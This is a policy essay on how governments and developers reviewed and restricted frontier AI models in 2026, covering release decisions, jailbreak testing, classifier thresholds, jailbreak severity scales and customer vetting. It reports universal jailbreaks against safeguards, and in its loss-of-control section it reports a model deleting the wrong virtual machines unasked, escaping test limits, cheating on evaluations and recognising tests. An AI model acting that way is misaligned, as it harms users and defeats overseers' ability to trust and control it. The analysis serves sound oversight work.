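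The limited preview began on 26 June with about 20 organizations. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI sent names to the government and got feedback on them. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI's own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), describes less government involvement, mentioning only partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* noted that OpenAI did not disclose the partners' identities or even what kinds of organizations they were.

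CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a general release, but a White House official denied this: "No such permission is required or granted." The model became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

That description of the order is accurate. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline, and a company in that position might reasonably treat a request as an instruction.

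The benchmark was not due until 1 August, so officials handled GPT-5.6 before the process they were supposed to follow was ready. The NSA was neither one of the two offices that made the request nor the agency that did the testing.

### What changed between June and July

The published evidence on GPT-5.6's capabilities explains the request fairly well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the July launch, reports that the flagship version, Sol, solved UK AISI's range The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had solved it in 6, so "Mythos-like" seems a fair description.

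The same evidence doesn't explain why the restrictions ended two weeks later. OpenAI's overall assessment of Sol's cyber capabilities was the same on 9 July as on 26 June. It rated the model below its "Critical" level because the model had found flaws in well-protected software but had not built a complete working attack on its own.

The safeguards did change. Four private firms had been attacking them since 3 June, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with everything they found before launch. But the main government finding on the public record was a reason for caution. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix those it received, but UK AISI expected to find similar ones.

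Several explanations fit what outsiders can see. CAISI's tests may have been reassuring, or the agencies Lutnick was worried about may have finished their reviews. Officials may have accepted OpenAI's fixes as good enough. They may also have decided that the restrictions were too burdensome, which would have required no new evidence about the model.

In the same month, CAISI (2026) published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, so it can describe its results publicly when it wants to. An American company's unreleased model raises confidentiality problems that a foreign open-weight model doesn't. But because the system card includes no CAISI results, an outsider can't tell whether CAISI's testing affected the release decision.

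### The possible decisions

Officials who have test results can choose from more than release and refusal.

| Decision | Who can use the model | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Everyone | The model adds little to what attackers already have |
| Release with conditions | Everyone, under agreed safeguards | The capability is dangerous but the safeguards hold up |
| Limited release | Selected organizations | Defenders need the model and the safeguards are still in doubt |
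| Bounded delay | Nobody until a set date | A particular test or repair needs more time |
| Refusal | Nobody, with no end date | The possible harm is very large and no safeguard is good enough |

GPT-5.6 moved from a limited release to something close to a release with conditions. Everyone could use it with safeguards on, and vetted security professionals could apply for a version with fewer restrictions. Under the order, the government can ask a company for any of the five outcomes but can't impose any of them.

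A bounded delay needs a rule for what happens if the agency hasn't decided by the last day. One option is to let the developer release unless testers object, but then a slow agency loses its chance to object. Requiring approval instead would let a slow agency block a release by doing nothing. Allowing release by default is probably better for an agency with as few staff as CAISI, provided it can ask for one short extension when it has found something specific.

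OpenAI complained mainly that the preview kept the best tools from defenders, among others. The company also argued that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, so holding it back would hurt defenders more than attackers. This is a strong objection to a delay or a refusal, but a weaker one to a limited release, because the selected organizations can be defenders, who then get the model before attackers do. But if the roughly 20 organizations were mostly large companies testing a new product, the preview had many of the drawbacks of a delay and little of the benefit. Outsiders cannot judge how well the preview worked without knowing what kinds of organizations took part.

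### A simple decision rule

Whether to hold back a model depends on how likely it is to be dangerous and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous if released, C the loss from holding back a safe model, and H the harm from releasing a dangerous one.

Releasing the model has an expected cost of p × H. Holding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Holding is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which works out as:

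p > C ÷ (C + H)

If a wrong release is 19 times as bad as a needless hold, then C = 1 and H = 19, and officials should hold any model with more than a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. Near that threshold, they should expect to hold about 19 safe models for every dangerous one. The companies that made the safe models would have a real grievance, but the policy could still be right.

H should include only the harm that the hold would prevent, so it is smaller when a comparable open-weight model will soon be available. It is also smaller for a closed model, which the developer can withdraw, than for an open-weight model, which people can download and keep.

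Adding a third option changes the picture considerably. Imagine that a limited release costs 0.3 if the model is safe, because some customers have to wait, and does harm of 2 if it is dangerous, because a partner might misuse it or lose control of its account. With C and H as before, the best choice is then:

- full release if the probability of danger is below about 2 percent
- limited release between about 2 and 26 percent
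- a complete hold above about 26 percent

These numbers are invented, but the general result should hold whenever a limited release gives most of the benefit at a fraction of the risk. This may be one reason Anthropic and the White House both chose limited releases when they were unsure. The range in which a limited release is the best choice shrinks if partners are careless or if most people who need the model are not partners.

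### How a test changes the probability

A test result is useful to the decision only if it can move the probability that a model is dangerous across the decision threshold. For example, officials might expect 40 of 1,000 models like the one under review to be dangerous. Their test might flag 80 percent of the dangerous models, but also 10 percent of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Share dangerous |
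|---|---|---|---|
| Test raises an alarm | 32 | 96 | 25% |
| Test raises no alarm | 8 | 864 | 0.9% |

Before the test, the probability of danger was 4 percent, just under the 5 percent threshold, so officials choosing between releasing and holding the model would have released it. An alarm raises the probability to 25 percent, so they should hold it. Three in four alarms are still false because safe models are much more common than dangerous ones.

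The same test could not change the decision for a model that officials already considered 30 percent likely to be dangerous. If the test raised no alarm, the probability would drop only to about 9 percent, which is still above the 5 percent line, so they would hold the model either way. With these error rates and that line, the test can change the decision only if the starting probability is between about 0.7 and 19 percent. If it is higher, officials need a better test or a stronger safeguard.

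This helps with the objection that 30 days is too short, which the Congressional Research Service raised as a possible gap in the order. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If a thorough test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models finds nothing wrong, the probability falls to 2.4 percent and officials can release the model. If they have time only for a rushed test that catches half, and it also finds nothing wrong, the probability falls to 5.8 percent. That is still above the threshold for release, so they should hold the model despite the clean result.

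A short testing deadline can work against the developer, because officials who follow the rule will find it harder to clear a model that testers had too little time to examine. If officials instead treat a lack of warnings from testers as proof of safety, they will clear dangerous models.

Thirty days is enough for most of the cyber tests UK AISI runs, but probably not for a laboratory study of whether a model helps beginners. The order lets developers approach the government while a model is still in development, so slow tests could begin on an earlier version, though that version may be weaker than the final one. Testing can also continue while trusted partners use the model, as it did for GPT-5.6, and after public release, though a problem found after release has already reached the public.

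### Disagreement about costs

Two people can accept every test result and still disagree about release. The table shows how the line moves with the costs.

| Cost of a needless hold (C) | Harm of a wrong release (H) | Hold if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 19 | 5% |
| 3 | 17 | 15% |
| 1 | 3 | 25% |

If everyone agrees that the probability is 10 percent, people who accept either of the first two rows will want to hold the model back, and people who accept either of the last two will want to release it. More testing would end this disagreement only if it moved the probability below 1 percent or above 25 percent.

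The public dispute over GPT-5.6 looks a lot like this. In its announcement, OpenAI objected to the downsides of restricting access and did not claim that anyone had measured the model wrongly. Officials presumably thought those downsides were smaller, or worth accepting.

Each side also has reasons to misjudge the harm from releasing or holding a model. A developer loses revenue every day it waits, so it will tend to overestimate the harm from any hold. Officials can expect blame for an attack that uses a model they cleared, but hardly anybody will blame them if a flaw goes unfixed because they held a model that defenders would have used to fix it. Agreeing on which results would justify a hold before the tests begin, when neither side knows the results, would partly remedy this. The NSA's threshold could serve this purpose if it came with a rule for what should happen to a model above it,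 but as far as outsiders know, it only determines which models are covered.

The probabilities are rough too, because no agency has a long enough record of past releases to show that a particular score means a 4 percent chance of serious harm rather than 1 or 10 percent. The rule is still useful because people who apply it have to say which number they disagree about.

### Dangers that a cyber benchmark misses

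The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, but testers were also concerned about GPT-5.6's biology capabilities. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Sol with OpenAI's biological content filters off. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found the model highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks and concluded that it could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, although the model's judgment was still limited.

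OpenAI rates all three versions of GPT-5.6 as "High" for biological and chemical risk, including the smaller ones. The mid-sized version, Terra, scored highest on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, with 84.1 percent when refusals counted as correct answers. The gap may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the best model at hacking is always the best at biology.

A cyber benchmark could miss a specialized biological design tool, which might be unable to hack anything. A defender of the order could argue that the benchmark will still catch most models that are dangerous in biology, because general-purpose models tend to improve in many fields together, as is true of GPT-5.6. CAISI can also test for biological risks under its own agreements with developers, and the "national security risks" in the reported definition may include them. A second benchmark for biology would cover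 the specialized tools, and the government already has experts who could help write one.

Loss of control, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it, is harder to cover. OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its users' wishes more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. In one case, a user asked Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others and deleted work on those without asking. After the public release, UK AISI told OpenAI that models had exceeded the limits of a cyber test that began on 25 July. OpenAI reported that two of the 19 events involved Sol.

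A threshold for this kind of behavior might not work well yet. METR tried to measure how long a software task Sol could complete, but the model cheated so often that METR didn't consider the result reliable. UK AISI also found that Sol sometimes recognized that it was being tested, which makes its good behavior in tests less reassuring.

Records of how a model behaves in ordinary work may be more informative than another benchmark. OpenAI's staff used Sol before its launch, and the company's monitoring had already detected the increase in unwanted actions. Officials could ask for such records at the start of the 30 days, and reading them would take much less time than designing a test.

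## Setting and testing safeguards

Before a company can release a model with conditions, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in July, someone has to write the conditions down. To build a filter, an engineer needs to know not only that the model is good at exploiting software flaws, but also which requests to block, how many mistakes are acceptable, what records to keep, and what to do when someone gets past the filter.

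Company policies often leave much of this open. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model with "High" capability. Competent engineers could build very different filters to meet that standard. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the same basic design, in which a capability above a threshold triggers extra safeguards. It acknowledges that companies can struggle to set the thresholds and develop the safeguards.

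Test findings can determine what a safeguard blocks, as they did for biology in Anthropic's Fable 5. The company's tests showed that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic therefore launched it with almost all biology questions blocked, and narrowed the block in August. The company estimated that perfecting the filter before launch would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

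### What Fable 5's classifiers should block

Cybersecurity needed finer distinctions because programmers routinely ask about security. In July, Anthropic published the four categories it trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers to recognize.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
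| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

A tester can check Fable 5 against this list. If the model writes ransomware, a safeguard has failed, and if it refuses to help install a patch, the classifier has probably made a mistake.

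The line between high-risk and low-risk flaw-finding is the hardest to test, because it depends on what other companies' models can do. A request that was high-risk in June might be low-risk by September, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed. To check the classifier, a tester would need an up-to-date record of which flaws other models can find.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes rating each request on five dimensions: its contribution to an attack, its risk, its technical complexity, its benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. The ratings depend on the request's technical content, not the user's stated purpose, which is sensible because attackers can lie about their purpose. Rating the frequency of legitimate use is also a good idea because it makes the designer consider how many people a block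 will inconvenience. But a hospital's security team and a criminal who send the same request would get the same rating.

### The safety margin

A classifier rates how suspicious a request looks, and the developer sets the threshold for letting it through. Anthropic set Fable 5's threshold so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. This also stops some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a weak jailbreak may unlock only harmless requests.

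An invented example shows what a margin can cost. Suppose a model gets a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 99 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 5,000 | 40,000 |

The strict setting stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 35,000 more harmless ones. If each mistaken block wastes a dollar of someone's time, stopping one more harmful request costs about $3,900. That is cheap for stopping a step towards an attack on a power grid, but expensive if the attacker could have found the answer in a textbook. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, reduces the cost because most users still get a usable answer.

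A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake. For the August biology update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85 percent less often. The company also verified that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on dangerous biology. It published no matching figure for dangerous requests that get through, so outsiders cannot tell whether, or by how much, the update reduced safety.

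*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues) measured both risk and needless refusals in some older models, using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 out of 100 for risk and 22 for refusing harmless requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66 and 1.4. OpenAI's o1 scored 22 and 5, so it was only a little riskier than Claude and refused far fewer harmless requests. Developers face a tradeoff between risk and needless refusals, but some manage it much better than others.

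### Repeated attempts and data retention

The error rate in a specification also has to allow for repeated attempts. In tests of safeguards against chemical misuse, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance of a break within one attempt at 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have even odds of success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. One person could make that many attempts in an afternoon. Suspending accounts after a few suspicious requests could therefore improve security more than halving the error rate, at least against attackers who can't easily open new accounts.

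Some attackers will spread a project over many requests that each look harmless. To catch them, Anthropic also searches past use for patterns of misuse. It can only search records it has kept, and neither of its posts about Fable 5's cyber safeguards gives a retention period. If a developer deletes records after 30 days and an attacker works for six weeks, the developer can't examine the first and last requests together.

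Longer retention has drawbacks. A bank, for example, may not want an AI company to store its source code for a year. Developers could keep only flagged conversations for longer, which would protect most customers' privacy but miss an attacker who never triggered a flag. A specification should at least state the retention period, so that officials can judge which kinds of misuse the developer could reconstruct.

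### Government tests of Anthropic's classifiers

CAISI and UK AISI were testing Anthropic's classifiers long before Fable 5. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of this work, including tests before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models with different levels of protection, from none to full, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. They also got design documents, a list of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' live scores, which showed how close each attempt had come to succeeding.

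The testers found several universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic fixed some of them individually and improved its detection of disguised requests. One universal jailbreak exposed a whole class of weakness, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards. This is fairly strong evidence that the tests were useful, even though the account comes from Anthropic, because companies don't usually exaggerate how badly their defenses failed.

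Government testers have live scores and design documents that real attackers don't, so they should succeed sooner. This access helps them find weaknesses, but it makes the time they take a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need.

The advantage has since shifted back and forth between attackers and defenders. In January 2026, Anthropic's defenses withstood 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). In February, UK AISI developed a stronger automated method of attacking closed models. By April, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Anthropic disclosed in the safety document for Fable 5 that AISI had also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with that model within hours and extended it to longer work by AI agents within days.

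The nonprofit FAR.AI reported a very different result in July in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models, combining publicly documented techniques. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

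FAR.AI's zero successes in 1,500 attempts are good evidence that Sol resists publicly known techniques, though the true success rate for attacks of the same kind could still be as high as about one in 500. The result is weak evidence about what a skilled team with new techniques could do, and UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for Sol in every round of its own testing.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

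Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order on frontier models. Officials had told the company that the launch would be the order's first test case, according to several sources cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Within days, the government learned that researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models, had found a way past the safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials called Anthropic on Friday 12 June.

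The two sides disagree about what happened next. A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the export controls. The government said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5, and that Anthropic did not take the request to fix it seriously enough. The official also said Anthropic had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. People in the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House thought Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more.

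A source close to Anthropic said that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic said publicly that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known. CNAS notes that the company had described the evidence it received as only "verbal".

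The accounts conflict less than they seem to. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A company can be willing to fix a weakness but unwilling to withdraw its product before seeing the evidence, and officials who wanted it withdrawn might well describe that as dismissing their concerns.

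The Commerce Department issued its directive the same day. It barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The department's legal authority to do this is debatable, but the directive took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

That included the defenders using Mythos 5, who already had the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block. A jailbreak of Fable 5 was therefore little reason to take Mythos 5 away from them.

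Over the next two weeks, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington and reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It also trained a new classifier to block the reported behavior. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

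Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases. In the rest, Anthropic believes the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

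Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's own account of this finding, with numbers, would be more useful than the company's summary. If the summary is accurate, CAISI thought well of the safeguards that the government had just treated as a national security problem. That would fit Transformer's account, in which CAISI's test results had little influence on the directive.

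### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's main technical argument was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The company found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same flaws. All eight weaker models it named, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw.

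The comparison matters for judging severity because it tests uplift. If Haiku 4.5 would write the same code for anyone who asked, withdrawing Fable 5 didn't keep that code from any attacker.

The comparison calls for caution because Anthropic ran it itself and didn't publish how many attempts each model got or what hints it received. Hints matter because a weaker model pointed at the right file may easily find a flaw that a stronger one might find without help in a million lines of code.

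More importantly, the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers had the model do. They may have stopped once they had shown that the safeguards could fail. The government claimed that the technique unlocked Mythos-level abilities in general, and finding easy flaws can't settle that. The decisive test would use the same technique on problems that Mythos 5 can solve and weaker models can't. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such abilities but has not described a test of this kind. CAISI could have run one in a few days, and publishing the result would have settled much of the dispute.

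### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic drafted a proposed scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing program. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has been used in software security for years. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

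The score depends on four things:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets and tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

Scorers add up the four scores to get a level. They can raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

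Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would now score zero because every scanner can detect the flaw.

The table applies the scale to the Fable 5 case as each side described it. The scores are illustrative, and neither side has endorsed them.

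| | Anthropic's account | Government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker public models did the same | At or near the maximum of 4, because the technique unlocked Mythos-level abilities |
| Breadth | Not scored | High, if it unlocked all of them |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Unknown |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Uncertain: the finders kept it confidential, but six companies reportedly found a way through |
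| Level | CJS-0 | Well above CJS-0, perhaps CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The scale doesn't establish who was right, but it shows that the answer depends almost entirely on the capability gain, which someone could have measured. If someone had, officials and Anthropic might have argued about that measurement on 12 June instead of about phone calls.

Because a zero ends the scoring, it also matters who does the scoring. A developer that tests a jailbreak only on the finder's examples can give it a zero in good faith and miss what else the jailbreak unlocks. This could happen often, because finders usually demonstrate something harmless. Scorers should have to try the technique on harder tasks before giving it a zero.

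CNAS proposed a rival scale four days before Anthropic published its outline. Like Anthropic's, it has four parts. One is a useful addition: whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks by AI agents, which matters because a serious cyberattack takes many steps. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process that reproduces each reported jailbreak, tests it on other companies' models and rates it. The government, rather than the developer, would then make the decisive measurement.

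In November, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. The framework scores almost the same four things from zero to three, and capability gain again limits the overall rating. On capability gain, the government's account of Fable 5 matches a three, meaning that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards, while Anthropic's matches a zero, meaning no improvement on existing tools. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

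A rating is most useful if it triggers a response. Anthropic has promised to start deploying fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, to notify the government of significant ones, and to let officials test the new safeguards. It has also set up a program for researchers to report jailbreaks and is creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that all frontier developers need effective channels for outside researchers. Without such a channel, a researcher's only options may be to publish the technique, stay silent or call the government, and in June a call to the government led to a shutdown.

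Anthropic hasn't set deadlines for responding to jailbreaks below the top level or, more seriously, said when it would withdraw a model on its own initiative. If the company and officials had agreed beforehand that, for example, a confirmed CJS-4 meant suspension and a CJS-1 meant a fix within two weeks, it would have been clear whether the 90-minute request was justified or excessive.

### The White House Accord

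The government's next step, on 29 September, was much less specific. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers companies agree to have: internal controls on their models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest.

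The accord's controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. Under the accord, companies should also ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. That wording followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached beyond their test environments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the administration and the companies agreed to on 3 December. The last column covers what someone outside the company could verify.

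| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team exists, if the company identifies it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who the auditor is, if the company names it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Whether the roadmap has dates and measurable goals |
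| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether it met, though a company that tried and failed has kept its promise |

These commitments are specific enough to check whether a company has set up the process, but not whether its safeguards work. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need to develop auditing standards, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), so they will hire auditors before anyone has agreed on what the auditors should measure.

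Under the accord, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditors are supposed to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". But a weak control can operate as its designer intended. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it expected people to find some jailbreaks. So an auditor who examined the safeguards on 12 June could have concluded that they were working as intended, and officials would have been just as alarmed.

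Voluntary commitments can still be worth having. President Biden obtained a set from AI companies in 2023, also without explicit rules. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites a review that found progress on red-teaming and cybersecurity a year later, but less on public reporting of what models could do. It was unclear how much of this the companies would have done without the commitments. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep their commitments, only some said they would.

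The new accord will probably follow a similar pattern, with companies doing the parts that also serve their own interests and being slower to publish unflattering results. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that they were already taking some of the steps. The January standards are the best opportunity to make the accord testable, since each company could include error rates, retention periods and response times. Agreeing on these jointly carries some legal risk. Crowell & Moring warns that regular meetings between competitors to set standards could raise antitrust concerns.

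### Fixed specifications and performance targets

A government that wants firmer rules could tell developers what to build or which tests to pass, or it could require a result and let them choose how to achieve it.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is close to a fixed specification. It defines a set of attacks that any frontier model should withstand, all publicly documented and already blocked by some developers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI notes that a person could find the components of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching. It is hard to excuse failing such a test. An agency with few staff could also automate the test, run it on every new model, and get results that depend little on who did the testing.

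However, developers can train their models to pass the list, and the list goes out of date. A standard from January 2026 would have missed the method that UK AISI developed in February. A rule prescribing a particular kind of classifier would be worse, because Anthropic might have needed permission to restructure its safeguards after the government's testers broke them.

A performance target avoids this by specifying how hard the safeguards should be to break. FAR.AI measures the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which was about $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A government could require this cost to be at least $10,000, or $100,000 for a model with more dangerous abilities, and developers could meet the target however they chose.

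The effort needed to break a model's safeguards depends on the attacker. UK AISI often broke Sol's within hours, but a less skilled team might have taken longer, so a developer could pass or fail the same target depending on who tested it. Some safes are rated by how many minutes they resist a skilled attacker with a specified set of tools. A target for AI safeguards would likewise have to specify the testers' skill, access and time.

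A safeguard standard would also need a limit on blocking legitimate work, since a model that refused every request would pass any attack test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a single index of how well models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. This suits a customer choosing between models, but officials should keep the two measures separate, because answering harmless requests well doesn't make up for helping someone make nerve agents.

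For a model with dangerous cyber abilities, a testable set of conditions might look like this (the numbers are placeholders):

1. The model withstands every attack on a public list that the agency updates each quarter.
2. Five government testers with live classifier scores find no universal jailbreak in 100 hours.
3. The classifiers block no more than 2 percent of a fixed sample of ordinary programming sessions.
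4. The developer keeps flagged conversations for a year.
5. It blocks a confirmed CJS-3 jailbreak within 48 hours and suspends the affected abilities if it can't.

Fable 5 might have failed the second condition, given how quickly UK AISI found a jailbreak, though CNAS doesn't describe the jailbreak as universal. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have failed it. If the best-defended models can't meet a condition, officials have to relax the condition, restrict who gets the models or accept that they are banning them. It is better to find out that the models would fail while drafting the rule than three days after a launch.

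The fixed list would probably help most in the short run, because attackers can choose the most weakly defended model capable enough for their purpose. In FAR.AI's July tests, the model that the government forced offline in June was one of the two best defended of the four tested, though it had its new classifier by then.

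## Verifying customers and deciding who gets access

A filter strict enough to stop criminals from writing exploits also stops the people companies pay to test their defenses. OpenAI measured this in August 2026 with requests for advanced security work, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards completed 1.5 percent of the requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted customers, completed 95 percent. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders were also running into high refusal rates on other frontier models.

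A developer can help defenders without helping criminals only if it has some idea who is asking. Banks have had a similar problem for decades, and AI companies have borrowed the name of the banks' solution, know-your-customer (KYC) rules.

### How banks check their customers

American banks must identify each new customer, verify the customer's identity, and find out who really owns a business that opens an account. They must also assess each customer's risk, examine high-risk customers more closely, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes these duties as a model for AI.

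Monitoring matters because a customer can pass every check at first and cause trouble later. A bakery might open a bank account with perfect paperwork, then start receiving large transfers from abroad six months later. An AI company has the same problem if someone steals a verified security researcher's account.

Regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts to avoid being reported, which is known as structuring.

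KYC is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. The 2024 federal budget gave FinCEN $229 million, more than twenty times what CAISI receives. No American agency does FinCEN's job for AI, so a developer that turns away a suspicious customer has no obvious place to report the customer.

### Customers who rent computing power

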